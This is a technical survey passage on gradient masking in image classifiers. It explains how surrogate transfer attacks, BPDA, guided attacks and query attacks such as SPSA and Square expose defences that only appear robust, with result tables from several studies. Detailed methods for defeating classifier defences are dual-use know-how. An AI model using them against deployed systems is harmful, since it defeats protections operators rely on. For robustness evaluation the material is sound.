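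A better measure is the cosine between the attacker's direction, u, and the shortest way to the boundary, n. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a perturbation of length ε along u crosses it when

ε · cos(u, n) ≥ r

The attacker therefore needs a cosine of at least r/ε. A cosine of 0.5 is enough if the budget is twice the distance to the boundary, and 0.1 if it is ten times the distance. Real boundaries curve, so it is more exact to measure the distance to the boundary along u, as Tramèr and colleagues did for undefended networks.

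On an undefended target, the local gradient is usually a fair guide to n, so the older measure works there. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the surrogate's and the target's gradients on MNIST, since those signs determine the FGSM perturbation. A chi-squared test, which measures how far two patterns depart from independence, gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813 for different surrogates, compared with 596 for a pair of random patterns. The signs agreed most often at the centre of the image, where the digit is.

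The test shows that the gradients are related but doesn't predict how well a perturbation will transfer. The surrogate with the lowest test score had the highest transfer rate of the nine designs, 75.74% at ε = 0.4. The test would be meaningless on a saturated target because it would compare the surrogate's gradient signs with the signs of zeros.

### A surrogate that learns from labels

The substitute attack by Papernot's team shows how an attacker can find a useful direction without seeing the target's gradient or its probabilities. Starting from a few images, S₀, the attacker trains the surrogate from scratch on the target's labels in each round, then adds a shifted copy of every image:

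Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F(x)) : x in Sₖ }

Here k is the round, F(x) is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave x, and λ is the size of the shift, usually 0.1. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the target's boundary. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. The set doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

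The surrogate can be a mediocre classifier, because an attack needs only a direction that leads across the target's decision boundary, and a rough copy can provide one. In the attack on MetaMind's network, the target was 94.97% accurate. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST images and reached 81.20%, and another started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad and reached 67.00%. With ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24% of the images perturbed using the first surrogate and 78.72% of those perturbed using the second.

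A surrogate can copy a target that has no useful gradient. The gradient of a nearest-neighbour classifier is zero almost everywhere, but a surrogate trained with a refined version of the procedure gave the same label as such a classifier on 85.67% of test images. A surrogate for a decision tree agreed with it on only 61.10%.

To test the attack on gradient masking, Papernot and colleagues trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed with the distilled network's own gradient but succeeded at every temperature with a surrogate's. They suggested that distillation shrinks the gradient near the training images, while the undistilled surrogate keeps the gradient that FGSM needs.

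The defence doesn't affect the surrogate because the surrogate is trained only on the target's labels, which don't change when the softmax is saturated. The labels contain information about where the decision boundary is, but not about how confident the target is on either side of it.

Ordinary training can still saturate a surrogate, as it did the ballot classifiers. In the MetaMind attack, the researchers trained each surrogate for only ten epochs per round, which makes saturation less likely. An attacker who trained for much longer on an easy task might have to use the surrogate's logits.

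### Targets trained on FGSM examples

The substitute attack gave a more complicated result on adversarially trained networks. Papernot and colleagues trained one MNIST network on FGSM examples of size 0.15 and another on examples of size 0.3. These are the success rates of FGSM against each:

| Training ε | Attack ε | Target's own gradient | Surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
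| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

On the network trained against perturbations of 0.15, the transfer attack succeeded much more often than the direct attack at both attack budgets. On the network trained against perturbations of 0.3, both attacks almost always failed at a budget of 0.3, and at 0.4 the direct attack succeeded nearly three times as often as the transfer attack. The researchers concluded that training against small perturbations only masks the gradient, while training against larger ones gives real protection from the black-box attack.

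The figures don't fully support the second half of that conclusion. The direct attack showed that at least 29.56% of the images had adversarial examples within a budget of 0.4. Transfer found at most about a third as many, so on most of those images it must have failed because the surrogate's gradient pointed the wrong way. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the target was robust. The perturbations fooled the surrogate itself more than 93% of the time in all four tests, so the attack worked on the network it was made for.

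Later evidence also suggests that training at a perturbation size of 0.3 doesn't prevent masking. Transferred perturbations beat FGSM on four of the five MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at that size. They tried several surrogates, whereas Papernot's team used one built from a small set of queries. A better surrogate might have raised the transfer rate in the Papernot experiment too, though the comparison isn't exact because the networks also differed.

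### Thermometer encoding

The attack on thermometer encoding gives figures for all the attacks in the linear example. The designers couldn't run ordinary gradient descent on an input made of zeros and ones, so they built their own white-box attack for it, called LS-PGA. They also used seven steps of LS-PGA for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, the combined defence gave these results:

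| Attack | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| LS-PGA, the designers' white-box attack | 80% | 20% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained network | 67% | 33% |
| BPDA, the white-box attack by Athalye and colleagues | 30% | 70% |

The transfer attack reduced accuracy more than LS-PGA did, which showed that LS-PGA had missed adversarial examples. But it accounted for only 13 of the 50 percentage points between the accuracy the designers reported and the accuracy under BPDA. The true robust accuracy could be lower still, since BPDA also gives only an upper bound.

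Under BPDA, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training does worse than adversarial training alone, which left accuracy at about 50% in the same study. Athalye's group explained that the network had learned to resist LS-PGA, the attack used in training, which was too weak to prepare it for a better one. Anyone who relied on the 67% accuracy under the transfer attack would have concluded that the encoding helps.

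The surrogate in this test was adversarially trained, like the target. A test with an undefended surrogate might not have revealed anything, because Mądry and his co-authors had found that perturbations from an undefended network barely affect an adversarially trained one.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. One adversarially trained target misclassified 22.2% of their images before any attack and 22.1% after PGD perturbations from an undefended surrogate. With the same budget of 16/255, an attack that used an adversarially trained surrogate raised the error to 62.0%.

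Zhao and colleagues' results for DiffPure, which cleans an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, depend just as heavily on the surrogate. DiffPure's error rate was 8.3% without an attack. Ordinary PGD perturbations raised it to 13.1% and those made with momentum to 21.4%, but perturbations from the adversarially trained surrogate raised it to 69.4%. Those from CDA, a network trained to generate perturbations, raised it to 62.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the noise DiffPure adds and removes can't erase perturbations that contain larger, more meaningful patterns.

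They describe DiffPure's claimed white-box robustness as a false sense of security. However, they didn't run a white-box attack on DiffPure at the same budget, so their experiment doesn't show that transfer beats a white-box attack on it. The results do show that an evaluator who tried only PGD on an undefended surrogate would have missed most of the errors.

### Feedback from the target

A transfer attack perturbs the image without using the target's response, which wastes much of the perturbation budget. In the linear example, the target's loss gradient reappears when the logit gap falls below about 103, because 32-bit arithmetic can then represent the wrong class's probability. Moving the image a distance of 0.89 in the surrogate's direction reaches that point. The attacker can then switch to the target's own gradient, which leads straight to the boundary. The resulting perturbation has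 a length of about 0.98, compared with 1.67 for the surrogate's direction alone.

BPDA can be understood the same way, as an attack with a partial surrogate. It replaces one layer of the target with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, but it evaluates each derivative at the values the real defence produces.

Using the smooth layer in both the forward and backward passes turns BPDA into an ordinary transfer attack from a very close copy of the target. Athalye and colleagues tried this on thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, and it did badly because the attack never ran the actual defence, even though the copy had nearly all of the target's weights.

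In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) describe another way to use a surrogate inside a white-box attack. They studied label smoothing, in which the training label gives the true class a probability below 1, sometimes as low as 0.5, and shares the rest among the other classes. They argued that strong smoothing flattens the loss close to the training images without removing the adversarial examples further out.

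This was demonstrated on CIFAR-10 networks that were trained on single FGSM steps from distant random starting points and differed only in the amount of smoothing. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 0% to about 75% as the smoothing increased. Most of the effect disappeared when training used ten attack steps instead of one.

Their attack, the guided projected gradient attack or G-PGA, runs the current image through both the target and an unmasked surrogate at every step. Let u be the target's logits for the perturbed image, v its logits for the original, and z the surrogate's logits for the perturbed image. One part of the attack's loss compares their directions:

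ℓ_dir = ln(1 + exp(cos(v, u) − cos(u, z)))

Lowering ℓ_dir makes the target's output less like its output for the original image and more like the surrogate's output for the perturbed one. The other part multiplies the two sets of logits class by class and divides by the length of the target's:

qᵢ = uᵢ · zᵢ / ‖u‖₂

The attack raises the cross-entropy of q while lowering ℓ_dir. Because q contains z, its gradient includes a term through the surrogate that can move the image even where u barely changes. Dividing by ‖u‖₂ also removes any effect of the overall size of the target's logits, which made the target's gradient fail under distillation. As the image moves, the target's response contributes to the next step.

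The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ε = 8/255. All five defences used label smoothing. Feature scattering and AvMixup are published variants of adversarial training, and Mask-AT is the network that Naseer and colleagues designed to have masked gradients.

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | PGD on a logit-difference loss, 100 steps | G-PGA, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
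| AvMixup | 43.2% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| Mask-AT | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| TRADES | 28.3% | 25.7% | 25.4% |

Feature scattering looks much more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but it has almost no robustness left under G-PGA. The surrogate adds little on the last two networks, whose own gradients were already useful. On CIFAR-10 the drop for feature scattering was smaller, from 68.6% to 40.9%, so masking accounted for only part of its apparent robustness there.

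The surrogate wasn't essential to these results. One attack in AutoAttack, which follows a ratio of logit differences, reduced the feature scattering model's accuracy to 3.0% on CIFAR-100 without a surrogate. Another, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, reduced accuracy to 40.84% on CIFAR-10, about the same as G-PGA. A better loss can therefore provide most of the improvement. G-PGA was faster, taking 88 minutes on CIFAR-100 compared with 581 for the version of AutoAttack that needs less computation.

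Naseer and colleagues also compared surrogates trained with TRADES at β = 0 (ordinary training), β = 1 and β = 6. All three guided the attack successfully, but the one with β = 1 worked best for a fixed number of steps. Slightly robust surrogates have a similar advantage in plain transfer attacks. Naseer and colleagues regarded TRADES as free of masking, although Li and colleagues later found masking in all their CIFAR-100 runs with β = 1. Even if the surrogate in G-PGA was also partly masked, it still guided the attack successfully.

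### The static model beneath a test-time defence

Some defences leave an existing classifier unchanged and add a procedure that runs on each submitted image. The procedure may clean the image or adjust the network's internal values before the final classification. The underlying classifier, called the static model, is an obvious surrogate because the attacker can compute its gradient in the ordinary way and the defended system uses the same weights.

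*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences of this kind. Of these, the anti-adversary defence is the closest to pure gradient masking. It finds the label that the static model gives an image, changes the image in two gradient steps to make the model more confident in that label, and then classifies the result. Raising the model's confidence in its own answer doesn't change the answer, except for rare numerical errors, so the defended system has the same decision boundary as the static model, but the extra confidence flattens the loss.

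The designers reported 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, against attacks that didn't include transfer. Croce's team used APGD to make perturbations on the static model, which served as the surrogate, and accuracy fell to 63.7% for both the static model and the defended one. The attack was equally effective on both models because the surrogate's gradient leads to the same decision boundary that the target uses. The designers had acknowledged that this attack would bypass their defence.

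SODEF, a less simple case, replaces the last layer of a TRADES-trained network with one whose output is the solution of a differential equation. Its designers reported 57.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.69% for the original network. They had attacked SODEF directly and had also transferred AutoAttack's perturbations from the original network, so they seemed to have covered the transfer attack.

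AutoAttack made the designers' transfer test much weaker than it appeared. It returns the original image if it can't fool the network it is attacking or if the network already misclassifies the image. It failed to fool the TRADES network on more than half of the images, so most of the "adversarial" images that the designers transferred were clean. AutoAttack also stops once it has fooled the network it is attacking, even though perturbing the image further would make it more likely to fool a second one.

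Croce and colleagues ran APGD with several losses on every image and kept the perturbation even if it hadn't fooled the static model. On 1,000 images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's transferred output and 52.2% on theirs. The 52.2% is slightly below the static model's 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the added layer gave no evident protection.

Transfer from the static model works less well when the procedure really moves the boundary. These are accuracies for some of the other defences in the study:

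| Defence and dataset | Static model alone | Defence under transfer from the static model | Defence under direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| AID-purifier, SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |
| Contrastive purification, CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| Closed-loop control, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 34.5% | 5.6% |

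SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Closed-loop control, which corrects the values inside the network, was attacked with a budget of 2/255. AID-purifier and contrastive purification each use a second network to alter the image before classification. The direct attacks used BPDA, adding EOT when the defence was random.

In every row the direct attack did more damage than the transferred one. The largest difference was on SVHN, where AID-purifier kept 62.0% accuracy under transfer and 29.1% under direct attack. AID-purifier uses a second network, trained to tell perturbed images from clean ones, and changes each image so that this network classifies it as clean. The defence is probably especially good at removing perturbations made on the static model. The designers tested it mainly on such perturbations, and their own adaptive attack was no stronger, so they overestimated its robustness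 in both tests.

A surrogate that includes part of the defence can work better than the static model alone. Another defence in the study, HD, alters each image in 20 steps to raise the static model's loss summed over all classes, on the theory that this disturbs wrong answers more than right ones. Differentiating through all 20 steps would take a lot of computation, so Croce and colleagues built a surrogate with only five steps, attacked it with BPDA and EOT, and tested the perturbations on the full defence. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 65.9% when the perturbations came from the static model alone. Without HD, the static model kept 63.0% under direct attack. HD therefore slightly weakened the classifier, although the transfer from the static model had made it look like an improvement.

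## When does a gradient-masked classifier also withstand black-box attacks?

A black-box attack can fail on a masked classifier even when adversarial examples exist within the budget. The attacker's surrogate may also have masked gradients, or may rely on different features from the target. A query attack may get back scores that never change. The defender may also have trained the target on the kind of perturbation the attacker sends. The target has become more robust only in this last case, and only to some attackers.

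### Surrogates with the same defence

An attacker who knows which defence protects the target might train a surrogate with the same defence, hoping for a closer match. If the defence masks gradients, the surrogate's gradients will be masked too. In the extreme case, defensive distillation, the surrogate's gradient rounds to zero, so FGSM returns the original image unchanged. The transfer attack then fails for the same reason as the white-box attack.

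Single-step adversarial training has a milder effect. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were weak even against undefended networks. Tramèr and colleagues also tried them on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, which had 19.8% error without an attack. They raised its error to 25.7%, while perturbations from an undefended Inception v4 raised it to 31.0%, so the surrogate with the same defence added roughly half as much error. When the two defended networks swapped roles, the choice of surrogate made almost no difference. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had 35.9% error with the defended surrogate and 36.3% with the undefended one. A defended surrogate may share more features with the target, which would offset its poorer gradient, but the experiment didn't test this.

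An attacker can repair the surrogate's gradient with the same methods that work in a white-box attack, such as computing the gradient from a distilled network's logits. Not every repair helps with transfer. Taking a random step before the gradient step greatly improved the white-box attack on these networks but made the perturbations transfer less well.

Papernot and McDaniel compared defended and undefended surrogates when testing their revised version of distillation. The revised defence keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the original cause of saturation. It runs each training image through a first network 20 times, switching off random neurons each time, and measures how much the logits vary. A second network then learns from labels that include an extra "outlier" class. The more an image's logits vary, the more probability is moved from the correct class to the outlier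 class in its label.

For the black-box test, Papernot and McDaniel gave the attacker surrogates with the same architecture and training data as the target. Some surrogates had the revised defence and others had none. Under three attacks, the target misclassified perturbed inputs made with either kind of surrogate at comparable rates, which were also comparable to the white-box rates. They concluded that the revised defence was less likely to suffer from gradient masking.

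If the defence had masked the gradient, the undefended surrogates should have caused more errors than the white-box attack, and more than the defended surrogates, which would have inherited the masking. Neither happened, so the experiment shows how to check for inherited masking but isn't an example of it. A test that used only defended surrogates couldn't have distinguished a sound defence from one that masks gradients.

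Papernot and McDaniel call black-box robustness "a compelling indicator of the absence of gradient masking". That inference is reasonable only if the black-box attacks had a real chance of succeeding. Here they probably did, since the same attacks fooled an undefended network more than 90% of the time. But the test covered only MNIST, and Papernot and McDaniel described their evaluation as preliminary.

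### Surrogates that rely on different features

Attacks computed on a surrogate with useful gradients can still transfer poorly to the target. Perturbations transfer best between networks that use the same features, and adversarial training changes which features a network uses.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured this with nine transfer attacks and 181 models, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the targets' average error across the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with the median accuracy under a white-box attack among the defended models they collected.

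| Dataset | Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 26.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.56% |

On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. The difference was larger for the stronger attacks. On defended CIFAR-10 targets, the best attack with an undefended surrogate added 4.61 percentage points of error, and the best with a defended surrogate added 17.19. An evaluator who used only undefended surrogates would have underestimated the added error by a factor of 3.7.

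Fenaux and colleagues chose ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, from the least to the most robust, and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its perturbations transferred.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found the same pattern on ImageNet. To investigate why, they computed the cosine between each surrogate's input gradient and each target's for 1,000 images. Robust targets had gradients closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of undefended ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different.

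GHOST, an attack that makes random changes to the surrogate's internal connections, succeeded more often when the surrogate and target were both undefended or both robust. With a budget of 4/255, it changed an undefended ResNet-50's label on 49.36% of images with an undefended surrogate and on 17.95% with a robust one. Against Swin-L, a highly robust transformer, the same attack succeeded on 0.53% of images with the undefended surrogate and 8.16% with the robust one.

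Djilani and colleagues tested a model that combined a robust network with an undefended one. It resisted AutoAttack better than any other model in the study, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older adversarially trained networks. The researchers suggest that the undefended network made it vulnerable to perturbations from undefended surrogates.

### Were the defended targets masked?

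Both studies took their defended targets from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Since AutoAttack includes a query attack and a loss that withstands saturation, a model protected only by masking should rank low. Fenaux and colleagues also included low-ranked models and didn't check each one for masking, so a few may have masked gradients.

The models in *RobustBlack* look mostly unmasked. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images and Square on 16.05%, while the best pure transfer attack from an undefended surrogate succeeded on only 2.92%. Access to the target's gradient therefore seems to have helped the attacker a lot, as it should when the gradient is useful. Part of the gap between AutoAttack and Square could come from how many queries each used.

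These results therefore describe targets that are at least partly robust, and don't carry over directly to targets that only mask their gradients. A distilled network learns from ordinary images and probably uses mostly the same features as an undefended network, so attacks from an undefended surrogate transfer well to it. A network that combines adversarial training with masking is harder to test, because the masking defeats the white-box attack and the network's features differ too much from an undefended surrogate's for the transfer attack to work.

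A classifier that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training was such a target. The surrogate that exposed its weakness was adversarially trained but didn't use the encoding, so it probably shared the target's more robust features and still had a usable gradient.

### Queries that return a flat score

Some query attacks estimate the target's gradient from the scores it returns. The simplest method changes one pixel at a time:

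slope at pixel i ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is the size of the change, and eᵢ is an image with 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. As h shrinks, the estimate approaches the target's own gradient. If that gradient is masked, an attacker who uses a very small h needs two queries per pixel to estimate the same useless gradient that a white-box attacker computes directly.

A larger h can recover a slope that the masking hides. Suppose again that a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth and that the loss rises by 1 for each unit of the rounded value. At a pixel value of 0.66 with h = 0.005, both queries return the loss for 0.7, so the estimated slope is 0. With h = 0.1, the queries use pixel values of 0.76 and 0.56, which round to 0.8 and 0.6. The estimated slope is then 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, which is the slope the attacker needs.

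Misleading curvature can disappear in the same way. In the one-pixel example of a degenerate minimum, a gradient estimated from small changes points right, where the loss stays low. At the two ends of the budget, the loss is 0.1 on the right and 5 on the left, so an attacker who compares them moves left. Tramèr and colleagues suggest another way to avoid curvature near the image, in which an attacker who receives scores takes a random step first and estimates the gradient from there.

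Saturation is harder for a black-box attack to overcome. In the linear example with a logit gap of 220, the boundary is 0.5 from the image in direction n. The 32-bit probability of the wrong class stays at zero until the image has moved about 0.27 towards the boundary. If n is spread evenly over 784 pixels, changing one pixel across its full range moves the image only 0.036 in that direction, so single-pixel queries return a wrong-class probability of zero for every h.

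SPSA does better because it changes all the pixels at once. If v is a random list of +1s and −1s, one pair of queries gives the estimate

v · [L(x + h·v) − L(x − h·v)] / 2h

In the same example, each nudge moves the image along n by h times a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With h = 0.01, almost no pair of queries will reach the region where the probability changes. With h = 0.1, about one pair in 130 will, and with h = 0.3, more than one in three will. These queries can go outside the perturbation budget because only the finished image has to stay within it. NES (natural evolution strategies) works similarly but draws the nudges from a normal distribution, so the width of that distribution determines how far from the image the attack can detect changes in probability.

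The form of the target's output matters as much as the size of the nudge. If the target returns logits, the attacker can see the gap of 220 and estimate its slope from even small differences. If it returns probabilities rounded to four decimal places, the wrong class's probability reads as zero until the logit gap falls below about 10, which is almost at the boundary.

Large nudges also have drawbacks. They average over details of the loss that a precise attack might need, and each pair of queries gives only a rough direction. If the loss is linear and the image contains N numbers, averaging the estimates from k pairs gives a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + N/k). To reach a cosine of 0.3, the attacker needs about 78 pairs on MNIST and about 15,000 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. An attack can therefore run out of queries and fail even if the target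 has no useful defence.

### Random search and label-only attacks

Random search attacks such as Square don't estimate a gradient. Square picks a random square in the image, changes its pixels by +ε or −ε, and uses the target's scores to decide whether to keep the change. Each trial is a large move, so small bumps and misleading slopes near the image have little effect. This is why Square revealed the masked TRADES runs that PGD had missed. But on a completely flat region the scores don't change, so Square can't choose between two trials and makes progress only if a change happens to reach the edge of that region.

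Label-only attacks avoid this problem by starting from an input that the target already misclassifies. SignFlip starts with a perturbation that fools the target, shrinks it, and randomly flips the signs of a few entries. It only needs to know whether the label is still wrong. Because saturation leaves the labels unchanged, it has no effect on such an attack.

A label gives an attack very little information. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack*, SignFlip succeeded on 4.29% of images, about a quarter of Square's rate. Even on the undefended ResNet-50, it succeeded on fewer than 40% of images with a budget of 4/255, while most of the other attacks exceeded 40%. So when SignFlip fails on a defended network, the attack may simply have been too weak.

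A defender can further weaken query attacks by adding random noise to each query. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested this existing defence by running Square on CIFAR-10 networks. After 1,000 queries, an undefended network kept 0.2% accuracy without noise and 66.2% with noise of standard deviation 0.02. The latter is almost the same as the 67.3% kept by an adversarially trained network without noise. However, the noise lowered the undefended network's accuracy on unattacked images from 96.3% to 89.2%.

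Noise alone probably didn't make the undefended network about as robust as an adversarially trained one, since transferred perturbations had reduced its accuracy to zero without noise. The noise mainly obscures whether a change made by Square helped, so it is the query-based equivalent of a stochastic gradient. An attacker could send each image many times and average the outputs, as EOT does with gradients. Averaging 100 outputs reduces the noise to a tenth, but 1,000 queries are then enough to test only ten different images. A query limit and a little noise can therefore protect a classifier whose decision boundary has hardly moved.

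### Ensemble adversarial training

A defender can also train the target on perturbations transferred from other models, so that those from a new surrogate resemble the ones used in training. Ensemble adversarial training was based on this idea and uses perturbations computed on fixed networks as well as on the target itself.

In ordinary adversarial training, a network can lower its loss by masking its gradient. Training on perturbations from other, fixed networks prevents this, because those perturbations don't depend on the network's own loss surface. The network can lower its loss on them only by classifying the perturbed images correctly.

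Tramèr and colleagues tested the trained networks with 20 attacks transferred from three networks that had played no part in the training. The table gives error rates on ImageNet with ε = 16/256:

| Network | Training | No attack | Own single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| | Single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
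| | Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| Inception v3 | Undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| | Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| | Ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |

The worst transferred attack raised Inception-ResNet v2's error by only 6.8 points, from 20.2% without an attack. The single-step white-box attack and the transferred attacks now gave similar results, so the transferred attacks had nearly lost their advantage. The gradients had also improved, with the approximation ratio for a single step rising from 8% to 14%. Two gradient steps now did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step, which hadn't been true of the Inception v3 with single-step training.

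The networks were still not robust to white-box attacks with several steps or a random first step. Their error rates were similar to those of the single-step Inception v3, on which the random-step attack had caused 64.8% error. Adversarial examples were therefore common within the budget, but the transferred attacks mostly missed them.

Tramèr and colleagues proved a limited guarantee for this kind of training. A network that withstands the perturbations it was trained on has bounded error against a new black-box attacker, provided that attacker is not "much stronger" on average than those used in training. The attackers in their test met this condition, since the iterative attacks transferred poorly and FGSM was the strongest. Attacks designed to transfer have improved since then, so the 27.0% may no longer be the worst case.

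The NIPS 2017 competition tested ensemble adversarial training on a larger scale. Entrants submitted black-box attacks, and the organisers scored each defence by its average accuracy against all of them. An Inception-ResNet v2 trained with this method came first of 70 entries in the first round, with 95.3%, compared with 97.9% on the same images without an attack. The winning defence in the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some of the attacks.

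The second-placed defence in the final round combined masking with this kind of training. It put random resizing and padding in front of the Inception-ResNet v2 and scored 92.4%. Athalye's group used EOT to reduce the accuracy of random resizing and padding to 0%, although they may have tested it with a different classifier. A defence that relies partly on stochastic gradients can therefore do very well against black-box attacks, because the network behind it has learned to handle transferred perturbations.

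### PubDef

PubDef carries the idea further by giving up on white-box robustness from the start. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker can download public models but can't train a new one, see the target's weights or send it many queries. The defender trains on perturbations from a few public models, using the loss

L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, x + δᵢ, y)

Each δᵢ is a perturbation made with PGD on one public model, and πᵢ is its weight. The perturbations don't depend on θ, so the defender can compute them once before training.

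For CIFAR-10, four public models supplied the perturbations. One had ordinary training, two had adversarial training in different norms, and the last had been trained to handle corrupted images. The researchers then attacked the network with every combination of 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, 264 in all. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under the most successful of the 264, alongside the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture on RobustBench:

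| Dataset | PubDef, no attack | PubDef, worst transfer | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 50.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

PubDef is not a gradient-masked classifier, because PGD with enough steps used its gradient to reduce its accuracy to 0%. An evaluator who tested only transfer attacks would have ranked PubDef well above adversarial training, which is far more robust to an attacker with full access.

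PubDef's robustness to transfer is still real in the sense that the network classifies most transferred images correctly, and this doesn't depend on the attacker misusing the target's gradient. The robustness also extends to attacks that weren't used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the strongest of the others.

This generalisation probably occurs because transferred perturbations resemble each other. Perturbations from surrogates adversarially trained in the same norm had an average cosine similarity of about 0.23, compared with a typical value of about 0.02 for two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The network can be robust in the directions these perturbations share and still be vulnerable in most others.

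It can still be attacked in several ways. Leaving one type of public model out of the training set can make it vulnerable along a shared direction, and accuracy fell by 31.7 points without the corruption-trained model. The Square attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.2% with 100 queries and 8.8% with 1,000. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate, perhaps using the target's own labels, or extract the weights from a model running on users' devices.

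"PubDef: Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models" recommends combining PubDef with noise and a limit on queries. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, the network kept 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries from the Square attack. This combination may be useful for a service that keeps its weights secret, but the protection also depends on the query limit and would disappear if an attacker obtained the weights.

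### Ineffective transfer as evidence against masking

A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is a sign of masking, but the opposite result is not necessarily evidence that the gradient is sound. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) uses that result to argue that the gradient is sound in EMS-YOLO, an object detector built from a spiking neural network. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them. A spiking network's neurons send only zeros and ones, firing when an internal value called the membrane potential passes a threshold.

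A spiking neuron's firing is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. To train spiking networks, researchers replace that slope with a smooth one, called a "surrogate gradient", much as BPDA does in an attack. The term is unrelated to surrogate networks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that an attack using the same replacement as training may be ineffective and give a false sense of security. It recommends trying several replacements until one works. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found obfuscated gradients in networks trained by a different method, and took the attack's gradients from a separate model. Masking is therefore a realistic concern for any spiking network.

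Kang and Baek attacked EMS-YOLO with PGD, using a loss that adds up the confidence of all its detections. Lowering this loss should make detections disappear. They measured the share of detections removed and the relative fall in mAP (mean average precision), which measures how accurate the boxes and labels are. Their quality corruption index (QCI) is the fall in mAP minus the share of detections removed:

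| Attack on EMS-YOLO | Budget | Detections removed | Fall in mAP | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% | −16.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% | +8.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% | +63.0 |
| APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% | +0.4 |

At 8/255, ten-step PGD left most of the detections in place but made nearly all of them wrong. Perturbations from other detectors didn't have this effect, and Kang and Baek called them "inert". They argued that if the gradients had been obfuscated, transfer attacks would have outperformed the white-box attack.

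The QCI measures whether detections and accuracy fall together, so an attack that destroys both can score near zero. It therefore doesn't show that the transferred perturbations had no effect. The QCI for transfer into EMS-YOLO was −13 or lower, so the share of detections removed exceeded the fall in mAP by at least 13 points. Unless the perturbations improved mAP, they removed at least 13% of the detections, and they may have done much more damage. The white-box attack at 2/255 had a similar QCI of −16.3 and cut mAP by 59.1%.

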